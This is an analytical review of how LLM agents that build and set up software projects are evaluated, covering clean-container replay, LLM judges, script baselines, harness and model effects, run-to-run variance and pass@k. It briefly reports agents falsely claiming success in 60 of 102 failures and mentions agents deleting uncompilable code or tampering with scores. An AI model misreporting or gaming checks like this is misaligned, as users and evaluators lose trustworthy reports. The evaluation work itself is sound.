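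Fewer builds count as successes if the program must also run. An earlier paper also titled *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, February 2026) separates three levels of success. A project is installable if its installation or build commands work, testable if a test command works, and runnable if its main program or an integration test works. Of 24 C and C++ projects, the paper's agent made 23 installable, 20 testable and 17 runnable. Of 122 Python projects from Repo2Run, it made 110 testable but only 55 runnable.

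Half of the testable Python projects therefore never reached the highest level. Some of them may be libraries, which have no main program to run. The levels are also fairly lenient, because each requires only one successful command, and a command that prints a version number can count as a test. The agent chooses the commands, so a different choice could change the result.

### Replaying the recipe in a clean container

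If an evaluator applies these checks in the container where the agent worked, a build may pass only because that container holds things the agent's final script would not produce. For example, an agent building mozjpeg might get the error "Could NOT find PNG", install libpng by hand, and then build successfully. If it leaves the installation command out of its script, the next person to run the script in a fresh container will get the same error. A temporary setting or a package left over from an earlier attempt can cause the same problem.

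The remedy is a clean replay. The evaluator runs the finished script or Dockerfile in a new container and checks the result there.

In their later paper (November 2026), Li, Lu and colleagues measured what happens when an agent doesn't save its repairs. HerAgent divides the work into blocks, such as installing system packages or preparing the tests. When a block fails, the agent tries repairs in the live container. It writes a successful repair back into the script, a step the team calls patch-back, and reruns the block from the last saved state. After the last block, it replays the whole script in a clean container.

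The team then ran an ablation, testing versions of HerAgent with parts removed or replaced. The model was GPT-5.4, and the 54 projects came from SetupBench, a benchmark in which each project has its own command to check that the set-up worked. The table converts their percentages into numbers of projects.

| Version of HerAgent | Worked in the live container | Replayed cleanly | Passed SetupBench's check |
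|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52 | 52 | 49 |
| Repairs not written back | 36 | 20 | 14 |
| One command at a time, repairs written back | 48 | 47 | 42 |

Without patch-back, final success fell from 90.7% to 25.9%, a loss of 35 projects. Li, Lu and colleagues attribute this to repairs missing from the script at replay. That explains only part of the loss, because 16 of the 35 projects had already failed in the live container. Perhaps some blocks kept failing because the agent reran them without their repairs.

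The replay itself still had a large effect. It eliminated 16 of the 36 set-ups that had worked live, compared with none of 52 for the full system and one of 48 for the version that ran single commands but saved its repairs. An evaluator who checked only the live containers would have counted those 16 as successes, even though the script could not reproduce them.

A build can replay cleanly and still be incorrect. Without patch-back, 6 of the 20 set-ups that replayed cleanly failed SetupBench's check. Replay works best combined with another criterion, such as passing tests. It takes little extra work for CXXCrafter, because the agent's output is already a Dockerfile. The evaluator only has to make Docker repeat every step, since by default it reuses saved results for unchanged steps.

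### When a language model is the judge

Checking hundreds of builds by hand takes a long time, and an agent needs a verdict after every round. Yu and colleagues found that fixed rules and keyword searches often missed non-error failures because the output varied so much. CXXCrafter's LLM judge therefore applies two broader criteria:

- The *static criterion* concerns the Dockerfile. It must contain build commands, and they must build the default target or the main components described in the project's documentation.
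- The *dynamic criterion* concerns the log. It must show that the build commands ran successfully, for example through progress messages from the compiler.

If Docker reports an error, the LLM reads the latest 50 log entries. If not, it reads the Dockerfile and the last 200 lines of the log, because a silent failure is harder to recognise. The LLM then checks whether its own reasoning followed both criteria. If it didn't, the build counts as a failure.

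Yu and colleagues tested the judge with four models on the Top100 projects, for a total of 400 builds. The judge accepted 249, and they confirmed each one by hand. This is strong evidence that the judge rarely accepts a build that breaks its rules. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is about 1.2%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the judge "accurately identifies all successful builds", but the 249 confirmations can't establish this. Someone would also have to check the 151 rejected builds for any that had worked. The team says it inspected all build results by hand, but doesn't report how many rejections it examined or overturned. Many of the 151 probably ended with an obvious error. Still, a wrong rejection lowers the score and sends a working build back to the agent for unnecessary changes.

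The people who confirmed the 249 builds applied the same two criteria as the LLM. Their agreement shows that the LLM applied the criteria correctly, but it can't reveal a flaw in them. For example, neither criterion requires anyone to run the program.

Of the 75 projects that CXXCrafter built with GPT-4o, 24 produced test programs. Yu and colleagues ran these tests, and 22 of the 24 projects passed. They attribute the two failures to missing equipment, a sound device for the audio library libsoundio and a display for the chess engine Stockfish. The second explanation is odd, since Stockfish has no graphical interface. The other 51 projects had no test of this kind.

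The team also reports comparing the files from all 75 builds with files from human builds and finding them "completely consistent". But the programmers had failed to build three of the 75 (cquery, Paddle and DOOM), so there should have been at most 72 human builds to compare, unless someone completed the other three later. It is also unclear what "consistent" means. Two correct builds of the same source code often differ in a few bytes, since compilers can record dates and folder names in their output. The team may have compared only the file names.

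The three exceptions matter because the agent did better than people on them. No human output exists for these projects, so a criterion based on it can't confirm that the agent's builds succeeded. For DOOM, starting the game and playing it for a minute would be more convincing than checking the log again.

RepoLaunch also uses an LLM to confirm its builds after the tests have run. Li and colleagues checked 100 accepted builds by hand and found two that were incomplete, both of which a later stage of RepoLaunch caught. If those 100 were a random sample, the true share of accepted builds that are incomplete could be from about 0.2% to 7%.

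Li and colleagues examined 100 failed builds to find the causes, and had an LLM classify the rest. Of the C and C++ failures, 61% were builds that ran out of time or memory. The team believes that more time and better hardware would resolve most of these. For these builds, a verdict of failure means only that the agent did not finish within the limits, which included 30 minutes per command.

Li, Lu and colleagues classified 904 failed attempts from HerAgent's main experiments and found that in 12.5% of them, the test command or its settings did not suit the project. In one case, pytest stopped with a syntax error because it tried to read a template file that had a placeholder instead of a module name. Such failures don't show that the software was badly installed.

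### Setting a criterion and checking it

The following procedure combines the best of these methods. It takes more work than reading exit codes, but most of that work is done once per project and can be reused for every build method being compared.

1. **Decide what the build is for.** List the components that this purpose requires, and decide in advance whether optional ones count.
2. **Prepare the evidence before any method runs.** For each project, record the expected files, the version number and a command with a known result. For mozjpeg, the command could compress a small image that another program then opens. Build the project once to learn which tests should pass. If nobody can build it, take what you can from the documentation.
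3. **Replay the final recipe.** Use a new container, turn off Docker's reuse of earlier results, and apply the checks there. Keep the expected answers out of the agent's reach. *Multi-step SWE* does this by running the agent's code under a restricted account that can't read the answers or change the score.
4. **Record uncertain cases separately.** Running out of time and lacking a sound card are different from a compiler error. Publish the score under a loose and a strict criterion, so that readers can see how much depends on the choice.
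5. **Audit both verdicts.** Draw a random sample of accepted builds and another of rejected ones, separately for each method. The auditors should not know the original verdict or which method produced the build. They should try to use the software, because rereading the log would repeat the judge's mistakes.

The audit can then correct the success rate:

corrected rate = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

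Here *p* is the share of builds that the judge accepted, *a* is the share of audited acceptances that were wrong, and *b* is the share of audited rejections that were wrong. In CXXCrafter's test with four models, *p* was 249/400, or 62%, and *a* was zero. Nobody has published a value for *b*. If auditors checked 50 of the 151 rejected builds and found that five worked, *b* would be 0.1 and the corrected rate would be 66%.

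Even if an audit of 50 rejections finds no mistakes, as many as 6% of all rejections could still be wrong. That would hardly affect a comparison between methods 20 points apart, but confirming a lead of two or three points would take a much larger audit.

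## Scripts and single model answers as baselines

An agent's lead over a script or a single model answer means little if that baseline never had a reasonable chance.

### How the scripts work

A heuristic baseline relies on a table that pairs each type of build file with fixed commands. It has four steps:

1. Search the project's folder for known build files, such as `CMakeLists.txt`, `configure` or `Makefile`.
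2. Look up the default commands for each file.
3. Run the first set of commands and check whether the build succeeded.
4. If it failed, delete whatever it left behind and try the next set, until a build succeeds or no commands remain.

Yu and colleagues wrote a script like this for more than 20 build systems. It built 21 of the Top100 projects, 18 of them with CMake. The team reported the same total when they ran default commands by hand and used each project's documentation to choose its main build system, so the script's failures probably weren't due to choosing the wrong one. Missing dependencies caused 51 failures. Another 17 came from missing or incompatible tools, such as the wrong version of the build system Bazel for Google's mediapipe. The other 11 projects needed different commands, such as `make build` instead of plain `make` for LocalAI.

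OSS-Fuzz-Gen's builder has nothing to run if the files it expects are absent. GHCC, which researchers have used to create datasets of compiled programs, has more rules. It replaces the compiler with a wrapper that removes troublesome options, including the one that turns warnings into errors. If `make` stops within two seconds with the message "Missing separator", GHCC tries BSD Make, a variant with slightly different syntax. Assemblage follows a similar routine, but its developers designed it mainly to produce Windows programs.

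Li and colleagues tested two other tools in 2026, Railpack and pipreqs. Railpack, made by Railway, uses hand-written rules for several languages to turn an application's source code into a container image. Pipreqs handles only Python. It reads a project's import statements and lists the packages to install.

| Script | Projects | Built by the script | Built by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default commands | Top100 | 21 of 100 | 75 (CXXCrafter) |
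| Default commands | Awesome-CPP | 272 of 652 | 512 (CXXCrafter) |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | CompileAgentBench | 25 of 100 | 89 (CompileAgent) |
| GHCC | Build-Bench, strict success | about 15 of 148 | about 100 (OSS-Build-Agent) |
| Assemblage | Build-Bench, strict success | about 9 of 148 | about 100 (OSS-Build-Agent) |
| Railpack | RepoLaunch benchmark, C/C++ | 5 of 16 | 13 (RepoLaunch) |
| Railpack | RepoLaunch benchmark, Python | 10 of 42 | 33 (RepoLaunch) |
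| pipreqs | RepoLaunch benchmark, Python | 17 of 42 | 33 (RepoLaunch) |

The agents used GPT-4o in the first three rows, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Build-Bench and GPT-5 for RepoLaunch. Success criteria differ between benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Across all the languages in the RepoLaunch benchmark, Railpack built 48 of 152 instances (32%) and RepoLaunch built 120 (79%).

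### Were the scripts fair opponents?

Yu and colleagues' script started without any of the projects' dependencies and had no step to install them, whereas CXXCrafter could add an `apt-get install` line to its Dockerfile whenever something was missing. This difference largely explains why the script built 21 projects and CXXCrafter built 75. The script's result is a fair measure of what default commands achieve on a clean machine, but the gap doesn't show that the job needs an LLM.

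The starting container matters even for an agent. RepoLaunch normally starts from an image with the usual tools for the project's language already installed. When Li and colleagues made it start from plain Ubuntu, the number of successful builds fell from 120 to 102. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that these images don't affect the success rate, which seems inconsistent with that result. Since an agent can install missing tools itself, a prepared container should help even more with a script that can't.

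Several of the scripts were also used for tasks they were not designed for. GHCC tells `make` to continue after errors because it is meant to collect as many compiled files as possible. This helps explain why two thirds of its completions on Build-Bench failed the strict check. As published, GHCC also starts only from a `Makefile` or `Makefile.am`, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as handling `CMakeLists.txt` too. If they ran the published version, it could not have built many of the 60 Build-Bench projects that use CMake. Assemblage was used to build Linux software. Railpack creates images for running applications, which have little need for test tools, but Li and colleagues counted a build only if most of the project's tests passed.

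In the researchers' defence, these were the tools available. Other teams relied on datasets that GHCC produced, so it is reasonable to ask whether an agent would have produced more. But a large lead over such a tool can make an agent look better than it is. Hu and colleagues report that CompileAgent improves the success rate by up to 71 percentage points. That figure compares CompileAgent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which built 96 projects, with OSS-Fuzz-Gen, which built 25.

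Hu and colleagues also tried two simpler LLM methods with the same model, GPT-4o mini. In one, the model wrote new documentation for each project, including build instructions. In the other, it searched a database of passages from files such as README and INSTALL. These methods built 79 and 78 projects respectively, so CompileAgent led them by only 17 and 18 points. Both seem to have kept CompileAgent's master agent, which makes them simplified agents rather than single-turn baselines.

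### A stronger script

A better script would start from a container with the standard compilers and a few dozen common development packages, such as those for OpenSSL, zlib, libpng and Boost. After each failure, it would search the log for a familiar pattern and look up the missing item. Suppose the build of OpenRCT2, a game that uses the SDL2 library, stops because the compiler can't find `SDL.h`. On Ubuntu, `apt-file search SDL.h` lists the packages that contain a file with this name, including `libsdl2-dev`. The script installs that package and runs the build again. It stops when the build succeeds or the same error comes back.

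Some lookups are ambiguous. The search for `SDL.h` can also return a package for the older SDL 1.2, so the script needs a rule for choosing between packages. It also needs a pattern for each common form of error, since CMake, the compiler and the linker report a missing library differently.

Parts of this script already exist. GHCC can record which libraries the failed builds needed and match them to Ubuntu packages, which the user then adds to the container before running everything again. Zhang and colleagues gave every method a container with minimal packages, so they probably tested GHCC without this step.

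Another approach is to reuse dependency lists that people have already made. spcl's *Fetch, Build and Analyze Code* (2018), a tool from a research group at ETH Zurich, does this for software in the Debian Linux distribution. Debian's packagers record each program's build dependencies, and the command `apt build-dep` installs them. For projects taken directly from GitHub, the tool falls back on default commands and has no step for installing dependencies. Years before LLM agents existed, *The Java Build Framework* (Martins, Achar and Lopes, 2018) reported that its tool could compile "a large percentage" of open-source Java projects.

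None of the four teams that compared scripts with agents tested a script that installs what it finds missing. We can roughly estimate how well one would do on Top100 from Yu and colleagues' error counts, which include 263 missing libraries. If these all belonged to the 51 projects that failed because of dependencies, each of those projects lacked an average of about five. A script that found the right package 90% of the time would find all five for 59% of the projects, or about 30. With the 21 projects that default commands built, the total would be about 51.

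That is probably too high, because the team also recorded 121 errors of other kinds, some of which must have affected the same projects. A total in the thirties or forties seems plausible. CXXCrafter, with 75, would still be well ahead, but by perhaps 35 projects instead of 54.

Such a script would also fill a gap in the existing comparisons. Li and colleagues attribute the agents' advantage over rule-based tools mainly to the agents' ability to respond to errors. A script with a lookup table and a loop can do this without an LLM, so comparing it with an agent would show what the LLM adds.

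### One answer from a model

For their single-turn baseline, Yu and colleagues gave four models the same prompts as CXXCrafter's generator, but without the parser's findings.

| Method | Top100 (100 projects) | Awesome-CPP (652 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Script of default commands | 21 | 272 |
| GPT-4o mini, single answer | 17 | 132 |
| GPT-4o, single answer | 23 | 215 |
| DeepSeek-v2, single answer | 23 | 239 |
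| DeepSeek-v3, single answer | 25 | 264 |

On Awesome-CPP, the script beat all four models. It could detect which build files a project contained, while the models had to answer without access to them. That is presumably harder for a small library than for a famous program such as GCC.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on Build-Bench, where single answers from six models built between 30% and 37% of the projects under the strict rule, compared with GHCC's 10%. Their prompt gave the model much more help. Besides the README and the file names, it listed the software already in the container and told the model to install every dependency, an instruction GHCC did not have. The format of the answer may also have mattered. Yu and colleagues asked for a Dockerfile, and Docker stops at the first command that fails. Zhang and colleagues asked for Bash commands, and Bash normally continues after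 an error, so a harmless mistake does not necessarily make the build fail.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the same six models in OSS-Build-Agent, without its search for further instructions. The table shows strict success rates.

| Model | Single answer | With feedback loop | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.4% | 38.5% | 8.1 |
| o3-mini | 33.1% | 48.0% | 14.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.8% | 58.8% | 25.0 |
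| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.5% | 55.4% | 20.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 35.8% | 57.4% | 21.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 64.1% | 26.9 |

The models were within 7 points of one another on single answers but 26 points apart with the loop. A single-turn test would therefore be a poor way to choose a model for an agent, since it is weak evidence of how well the model repairs a failed build. The two set-ups used different prompts, so feedback may not account for all of the gains. These figures are the most recent comparison of single answers with the loop in the four studies, because Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison has no single-turn baseline. They come from models released by 2025, and newer models may well need the loop less often.

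A loop also gives the model more attempts, which could raise the success rate even if the error messages were useless. To separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts, researchers could ask for ten independent answers per project and count the project as built if any answer works. An agent with ten rounds has the same number of attempts, so any remaining advantage would come from feedback. None of the four teams reports this control for its single-turn baseline.

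### What the parser and the loop each add

Yu and colleagues tested CXXCrafter on Top100 without its parser and, separately, without its feedback loop. Together with the results for the full system and for single-turn GPT-4o, which has neither component, these tests cover all four combinations.

| | One attempt | Up to ten rounds with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the parser | 23 | 48 |
| With the parser | 22 | 75 |

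The parser made no real difference to a single attempt, since a gap of one project is well within the variation between runs. With the loop, however, the parser added 27 projects.

The likely reason is that these projects had about five errors each. If the parser's information prevents three of them, a single attempt still fails on the fourth. An agent with ten rounds has only two errors left to fix, so it is more likely to finish before the limit. Without the parser, the agent may also pick the wrong build system and waste many rounds on errors that don't matter.

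For this reason, the improvement can't be divided neatly between the loop and the parser. Removing the loop reduced the number of successful builds by 53, and removing the parser reduced it by 27. These losses add up to 80, but the complete agent built only 52 more projects than the bare model. The losses overlap because many builds needed both parts. An ablation that removes one component at a time won't reveal this overlap unless it also includes the version with neither.

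### Running the script first

Since scripts are so cheap, an evaluator or user could run one on every project and call the agent only when it fails, which engineers call a cascade. Li and colleagues considered using fixed rules for simple projects and decided against it. Running RepoLaunch on projects that needed only one command, such as `make`, cost about $0.15 each, compared with an average of $1.70. But about a third of the projects that looked this simple still had build or test errors, and the team saw no good way to identify them in advance.

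A cascade runs the script, checks the result, and passes any failure to the agent, so it doesn't need to identify in advance which simple-looking projects will fail. The main risk is that the check mistakes failed builds for successes, because those projects never reach the agent.

GHCC's completion rate on Build-Bench was 20 percentage points higher than its strict success rate, so a cascade that accepted any binary would wrongly count a fifth of all projects as built and never send them to the agent. If OSS-Build-Agent would have built those projects at its usual rate of 68%, the cascade's success rate would be about 14 points lower than with a perfect check. Running each project's own tests would avoid much of this loss, at least for projects that have usable tests.

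Judging by Li and colleagues' prices, a better argument against the cascade is that it would save them very little. The projects that a script can build are mostly ones that an agent builds cheaply. If a script handled 30 out of 100 projects, and each of those 30 would have cost RepoLaunch $0.15, the saving would be $4.50 out of about $170, or less than 3%. A single wrongly accepted build could easily cost the user more than that.

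A cascade might still build more projects than the agent alone, because an agent sometimes fails on an easy project. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the script's 21 projects CXXCrafter missed, but the number is at most 14, because CXXCrafter missed 14 of the 86 projects their programmers built, and those 86 include every project that default commands built. Running the script first would therefore have raised the total from 75 to at most 89. The gain would probably have been far smaller, since most of those 14 are likely to be difficult projects that the script couldn't build either.

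If the script fails, the agent should start in a fresh container so that leftover files don't interfere with the build, but it can read the script's log to learn the first error before it begins. Li and colleagues suggest a similar approach for a later stage of RepoLaunch, in which fixed rules would first parse the output of common test tools to reduce the number of calls to the model.

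## Running the agent: models, harnesses, attempts and limits

ExecutionAgent, an agent that works through a build one command at a time, has published success rates of 66% and 18% on the same benchmark of 50 projects, both with GPT-4o mini. Li, Lu and colleagues report the 66%, which they took from the developers' released results. Chen and colleagues got 18% when they ran the agent themselves. They only required the tests to run to the end, while the 66% counts only builds whose tests gave the expected numbers of passes, failures and skips, so the difference in criteria can't explain their lower score. The number of attempts can't explain the whole gap either. The developers allowed three per project and Chen and colleagues allowed one, but three attempts at 18% each would cover at most 54% of the projects, even if no project succeeded twice. Other conditions probably differed too, such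 as the project versions, the step limit or the starting container.

Anyone comparing two agents therefore needs to keep these conditions the same, or at least report them. The table shows how much results changed when researchers varied one condition at a time.

| Condition | Change | Agent and projects | Projects built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o | CXXCrafter, Top100 | 50 to 75 of 100 |
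| Harness | SWE-agent to RepoLaunch | GPT-5, RepoLaunch benchmark | 95 to 120 of 152 |
| Repair rounds | 5 to 10 to 20 | CXXCrafter, Top100 | 69 to 75 to 74 of 100 |
| Web search | Off to on | RepoLaunch, own benchmark | 109 to 120 of 152 |
| Starting container | Plain Ubuntu to one with language tools | RepoLaunch, own benchmark | 102 to 120 of 152 |
| File editor | Off to on | RepoLaunch, own benchmark | 120 to 129 of 152 |
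| Attempts | One to three | HerAgent with GPT-5.4, SetupBench | 39 (average) to 49 of 54 |

### Web access, containers and source edits

RepoLaunch built 78.9% of its benchmark with web search and 71.7% without it. Without search, it could still download packages and source code but couldn't look things up. The 11-project difference between the two runs could be partly luck, but the effect is probably real, because Li and colleagues also found that turning search off reduced the number of builds from 121 to 103 on 200 Windows tasks. Search also lets an agent find a published recipe for the same project. That is fine for a user who just wants the program, but it makes the score a poorer measure of how well the agent solves build problems.

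The starting container had a larger effect. Without the usual language tools installed, RepoLaunch built 18 fewer projects on Linux and 29 fewer on Windows, and its average build on Linux took 31 steps instead of 25. The team also removed the instructions that explain common build and test tools for each language. The paper reports the result as 72.3%, or 86 of 152, but 86 of 152 is 56.6%, so the loss could be anywhere from 7 to 22 percentage points.

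RepoLaunch normally has no file editor because it prepares bug-fixing tasks, and an agent that can edit the code might fix the bug in advance. Even without an editor, an agent with a shell can still change files with commands such as `sed`. Adding an editor raised the number of builds by nine.

Some old software can't be built on a modern system without changes to its source. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 tasks that involved setting up the software behind published research papers. One task was to set up SILT, a storage system from 2011 that relies on features since removed from TBB, a library for parallel programs. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line compatibility file and changed eight other source files, and SILT then built and passed the check. GPT-5.4-Mini tried simple text replacements, gave up, and reported that it had only partly succeeded.

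A ban on source edits would have turned GPT-5.3-Codex's success into a failure. But an agent that can edit the source could delete the part of the program that doesn't compile. A reasonable compromise is to allow edits, save a record of them, and reject any that remove a required component.

### Limits on rounds, steps and time

CXXCrafter built one project fewer with a limit of twenty rounds than with ten. The higher limit can't have caused the drop, because a run with twenty rounds includes the first ten. Yu and colleagues attribute it to the instability of the model's output. That instability affects the other figures too, so the gain of six projects from raising the limit from five to ten is also uncertain.

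Extra repairs often go to projects that will fail anyway. HerAgent is allowed up to 20 repairs per attempt. On Repo2Run-Bench, a set of 420 Python projects, it averaged 2.1 repairs on projects it built and 7.2 on those it didn't. On two of the other three benchmarks, the difference was much smaller or absent, so a high number of repairs is not a reliable sign that an agent should stop.

A higher time or step limit can help only when the agent fails because it reached the limit. In Wang and colleagues' study, the agent stopped by itself in 102 of the 181 failures and hit a time or step limit in the others. GPT-5.4-Mini stopped by itself in 42 of its 47 failures, so more time would have helped it little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped by itself in only 5 of its 27 failures and hit a limit in the other 22.

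In 60 of those 102 cases, the agent reported success. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex set up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models, and tested its library on a toy model. The test passed, but the paper's real experiment needed another package that the agent had not installed. Harnesses guard against this in different ways. RepoLaunch has a second agent that can reject a build and send it back, and CXXCrafter has its LLM judge.

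Time limits matter most for large projects. RepoLaunch attempted 997 C and C++ builds, and about 107 of them ran out of time or memory, accounting for 61% of the failures. If all of these had succeeded with more time and memory, the success rate would have risen from 82% to 93%. That is an upper bound, because some would have hit other errors later.

Step limits are hard to make equal because agents do different amounts of work in a step. Wang and colleagues ran all five models in the same harness, the general-purpose coding agent OpenHands, and counted both steps and the individual commands inside them.

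| Model | Steps per task | Individual commands per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 44.5 | 178.7 | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7 | 143.0 | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.8 | 84.5 | 27.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 15.2 | 115.3 | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 21.7 | 75.3 | 7.8% |

Grok 4.20 ran more commands than Gemini 3.1 Pro but used about a quarter as many steps, because it chained many commands together. A limit of 30 steps would have cut off many of Gemini's runs but few of Grok's. Gemini also rarely set a wait time for slow commands, so the shell often returned before they finished, which added steps without adding work. A shared time limit is probably fairer than a shared step limit, provided the machines and network connections are equally fast.

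### Separating the model from the harness

With the harness unchanged, CXXCrafter built 50 of the Top100 projects using GPT-4o mini, 57 using DeepSeek-v2, 67 using DeepSeek-v3 and 75 using GPT-4o. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini reduced the total by 25. Removing the harness's parser while keeping GPT-4o reduced it by 27, so the harness mattered as much as the choice between a company's small and large models.

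Li and colleagues more recently compared three models in two harnesses. The last two columns count only builds that also reproduced the known test results before and after a bug fix.

| Model | RepoLaunch, built | SWE-agent, built | RepoLaunch, also passed check | SWE-agent, also passed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 120 (78.9%) | 95 (62.5%) | 98 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 129 (84.9%) | 118 (77.6%) | 106 | 75 |
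| Claude Sonnet 5 | 138 (90.8%) | 124 (81.6%) | 127 | 80 |

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 5 built slightly more projects than RepoLaunch with GPT-5, so a better model can make up for a simpler harness. On the stricter check, however, RepoLaunch with GPT-5 led 98 to 80. That check requires test commands and a program that reads their results, and RepoLaunch has a separate stage for writing both. Its lead therefore reflects that stage more than its ability to compile software.

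The best harness for one model may not be the best for another. Chen and colleagues tested RepoLaunch and SWE-agent on the 112 instances of AES-Bench. With GPT-4o mini, RepoLaunch built 45 instances and SWE-agent built 27. With DeepSeek-V3, SWE-agent built 70 and RepoLaunch built 62. The researchers suggest that RepoLaunch's fixed workflow helps a weak model, while a stronger one does better with more freedom.

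That may be right, but it conflicts with Li and colleagues' results, where RepoLaunch led with every model. The two teams used different projects and models, and perhaps different versions of RepoLaunch. Chen and colleagues also ran SWE-agent three times and reported the median, but ran RepoLaunch only once. Their own agent, EnvPilot, which is SWE-agent with a memory of past problems, came first with 84 builds, just as Li and colleagues' own agent, RepoLaunch, came first in the other paper.

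The same component can also help one model and hurt another. Zhang and colleagues gave OSS-Build-Agent a search for build instructions and measured its strict success with six models.

| Model | README only | With search for instructions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 48.0% | 63.1% | +15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 53.0% | +14.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.1% | 67.6% | +3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4% | 58.1% | +2.7 |
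| Qwen3 235B | 58.8% | 60.8% | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 57.4% | 34.2% | −23.2 |

The search looked essential with o3-mini, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the gain was small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues think Qwen3 Coder did badly because a model specialised in code is worse at reading documentation. The share of its attempts that produced any binary also fell, from 84.5% to 48.3%. A drop that large could equally come from a technical mismatch, such as answers in a format the harness wasn't built to handle.

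The safest way to compare harnesses is to run each with several models. Wang and colleagues did something simpler and compared models in one harness, OpenHands, but they point out that their scores still reflect how well each model works with it.

### The same agent, run three times

Zhang and colleagues ran OSS-Build-Agent with GPT-4o on Build-Bench three times, without deliberately changing anything between runs. Its strict success rate was 54.7% in the first run, 45.6% in the second and 58.8% in the third. The average was 53.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The best and worst runs differed by about 20 projects.

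A model's output is partly random, and small differences grow over a long build. One run may follow a link to the right installation page while another tries a different link and never finds it. The agent also made more repair attempts per project in the better runs (the three runs had 6.9, 4.8 and 8.4, in order). The extra attempts may have caused the higher scores, but three runs are too few to tell.

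This variation matters for the comparison with CompileAgent, which scored 50.7% with the same model. OSS-Build-Agent's average is 2.3 points higher, but its worst run was 5 points lower. Zhang and colleagues show convincingly that their agent is better at finding build instructions, with 73.8% accuracy against 46.2%, but not that it builds more projects than CompileAgent when both use GPT-4o.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely word each time, reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Chen and colleagues tested EnvPilot at temperature zero without past notes in two separate experiments. It built 70 of 112 instances in one and 72 in the other. The totals nearly match, but the Go projects went from 5 to 7 out of 13, and the JavaScript and TypeScript projects from 17 to 19 out of 25.

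Success rates can also vary because something affects a whole run at once. Li, Lu and colleagues ran HerAgent with GPT-4o three times on Repo2Run-Bench and got success rates of 56.9%, 76.7% and 78.1%. If the runs differed only by independent luck on each of the 420 projects, the standard deviation between them would be at most 2.4 points, so the gap of about 20 points between the first run and the other two must have another cause.

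The first run was the worst, or tied for worst, in six of the team's eight combinations of model and benchmark. A network or API problem could have spoiled some early attempts, or the team may have changed something after the first round. Evaluators can reduce this risk by alternating between agents, project by project, so an outage affects all of them.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

Many papers report pass@k (any@k in Li, Lu and colleagues), the share of projects built in at least one of *k* attempts. The simplest way to measure it is to make exactly *k* attempts, but the result for a small *k* then depends on which attempts came first. Zhang and colleagues report a pass@1 of 54.7% for OSS-Build-Agent, the score of their first run. If the second run had come first, pass@1 would have been 45.6%.

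The standard estimator uses all the attempts and ignores their order. For a project with *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n*, all fail. The benchmark's score is the average over all projects.

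HerAgent's results with GPT-5.4 on the 54 projects of SetupBench are a convenient example, with *n* = 3.

| Successes in three attempts | Projects | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **54** | **72.8%** | **87.7%** | **90.7%** |

For a project with one success, one of the three possible pairs of attempts contains only failures, so its pass@2 is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The average is (5 × 2/3 + 19 + 25) / 54 = 87.7%.

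Pass@3 is 90.7%, below the 98% (1 − 0.272³) expected from three independent attempts at the average success rate of 72.8%. Failures are concentrated on certain projects, where trying again helps less, so pass@3 cannot be calculated from the average success rate alone.

HerAgent built only 25 of the 54 projects (46.3%) in every one of its three attempts. This number is more relevant to someone who needs a build to work every time. The same calculation gives similar results for the team's other benchmarks.

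| HerAgent with GPT-5.4 | Projects | pass@1 | pass@3 | Built every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent-Bench | 50 | 67.3% | 80.0% | 46.0% |
| Repo2Run-Bench | 420 | 82.3% | 94.0% | 61.2% |
| SetupBench | 54 | 72.8% | 90.7% | 46.3% |
| Installamatic-Bench | 40 | 80.0% | 92.5% | 55.0% |

If faults outside the agent spoiled the first round, the pass@1 figures and those in the last column are too low. Pass@3 is less affected because a project needs only one successful attempt.

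A high pass@3 is useful only if the user can tell which attempt worked. Good tests make this easy, but if the check is unreliable, each extra attempt is another chance to accept a broken build.

### Success rates in 2026

The headline results of 2026 are RepoLaunch's 90.8% with Claude Sonnet 5 and HerAgent's 80% to 94% with GPT-5.4. These results are not directly comparable because HerAgent's figures are pass@3. Its single-attempt rates are 67% to 82%.

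We also can't infer much about C and C++ from these numbers, because RepoLaunch's benchmark has only 16 instances in those languages and two of HerAgent's four benchmarks contain only Python projects. RepoLaunch's 82% on its larger set of popular C and C++ projects is a better guide, but that run used GPT-5 rather than the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. Zhang and colleagues' best result on Build-Bench, 67.6%, came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in early 2025. A newer model would probably do much better.

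EnvPilot scored 75% on AES-Bench with DeepSeek-V3, but its memory of past problems didn't clearly help with C and C++. It built 15 of the 25 C and C++ instances with the memory and 17 without. When Chen and colleagues gave the agent 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 notes, it built 16, 14, 15, 20 and 16 instances respectively, which looks more like noise than a trend.

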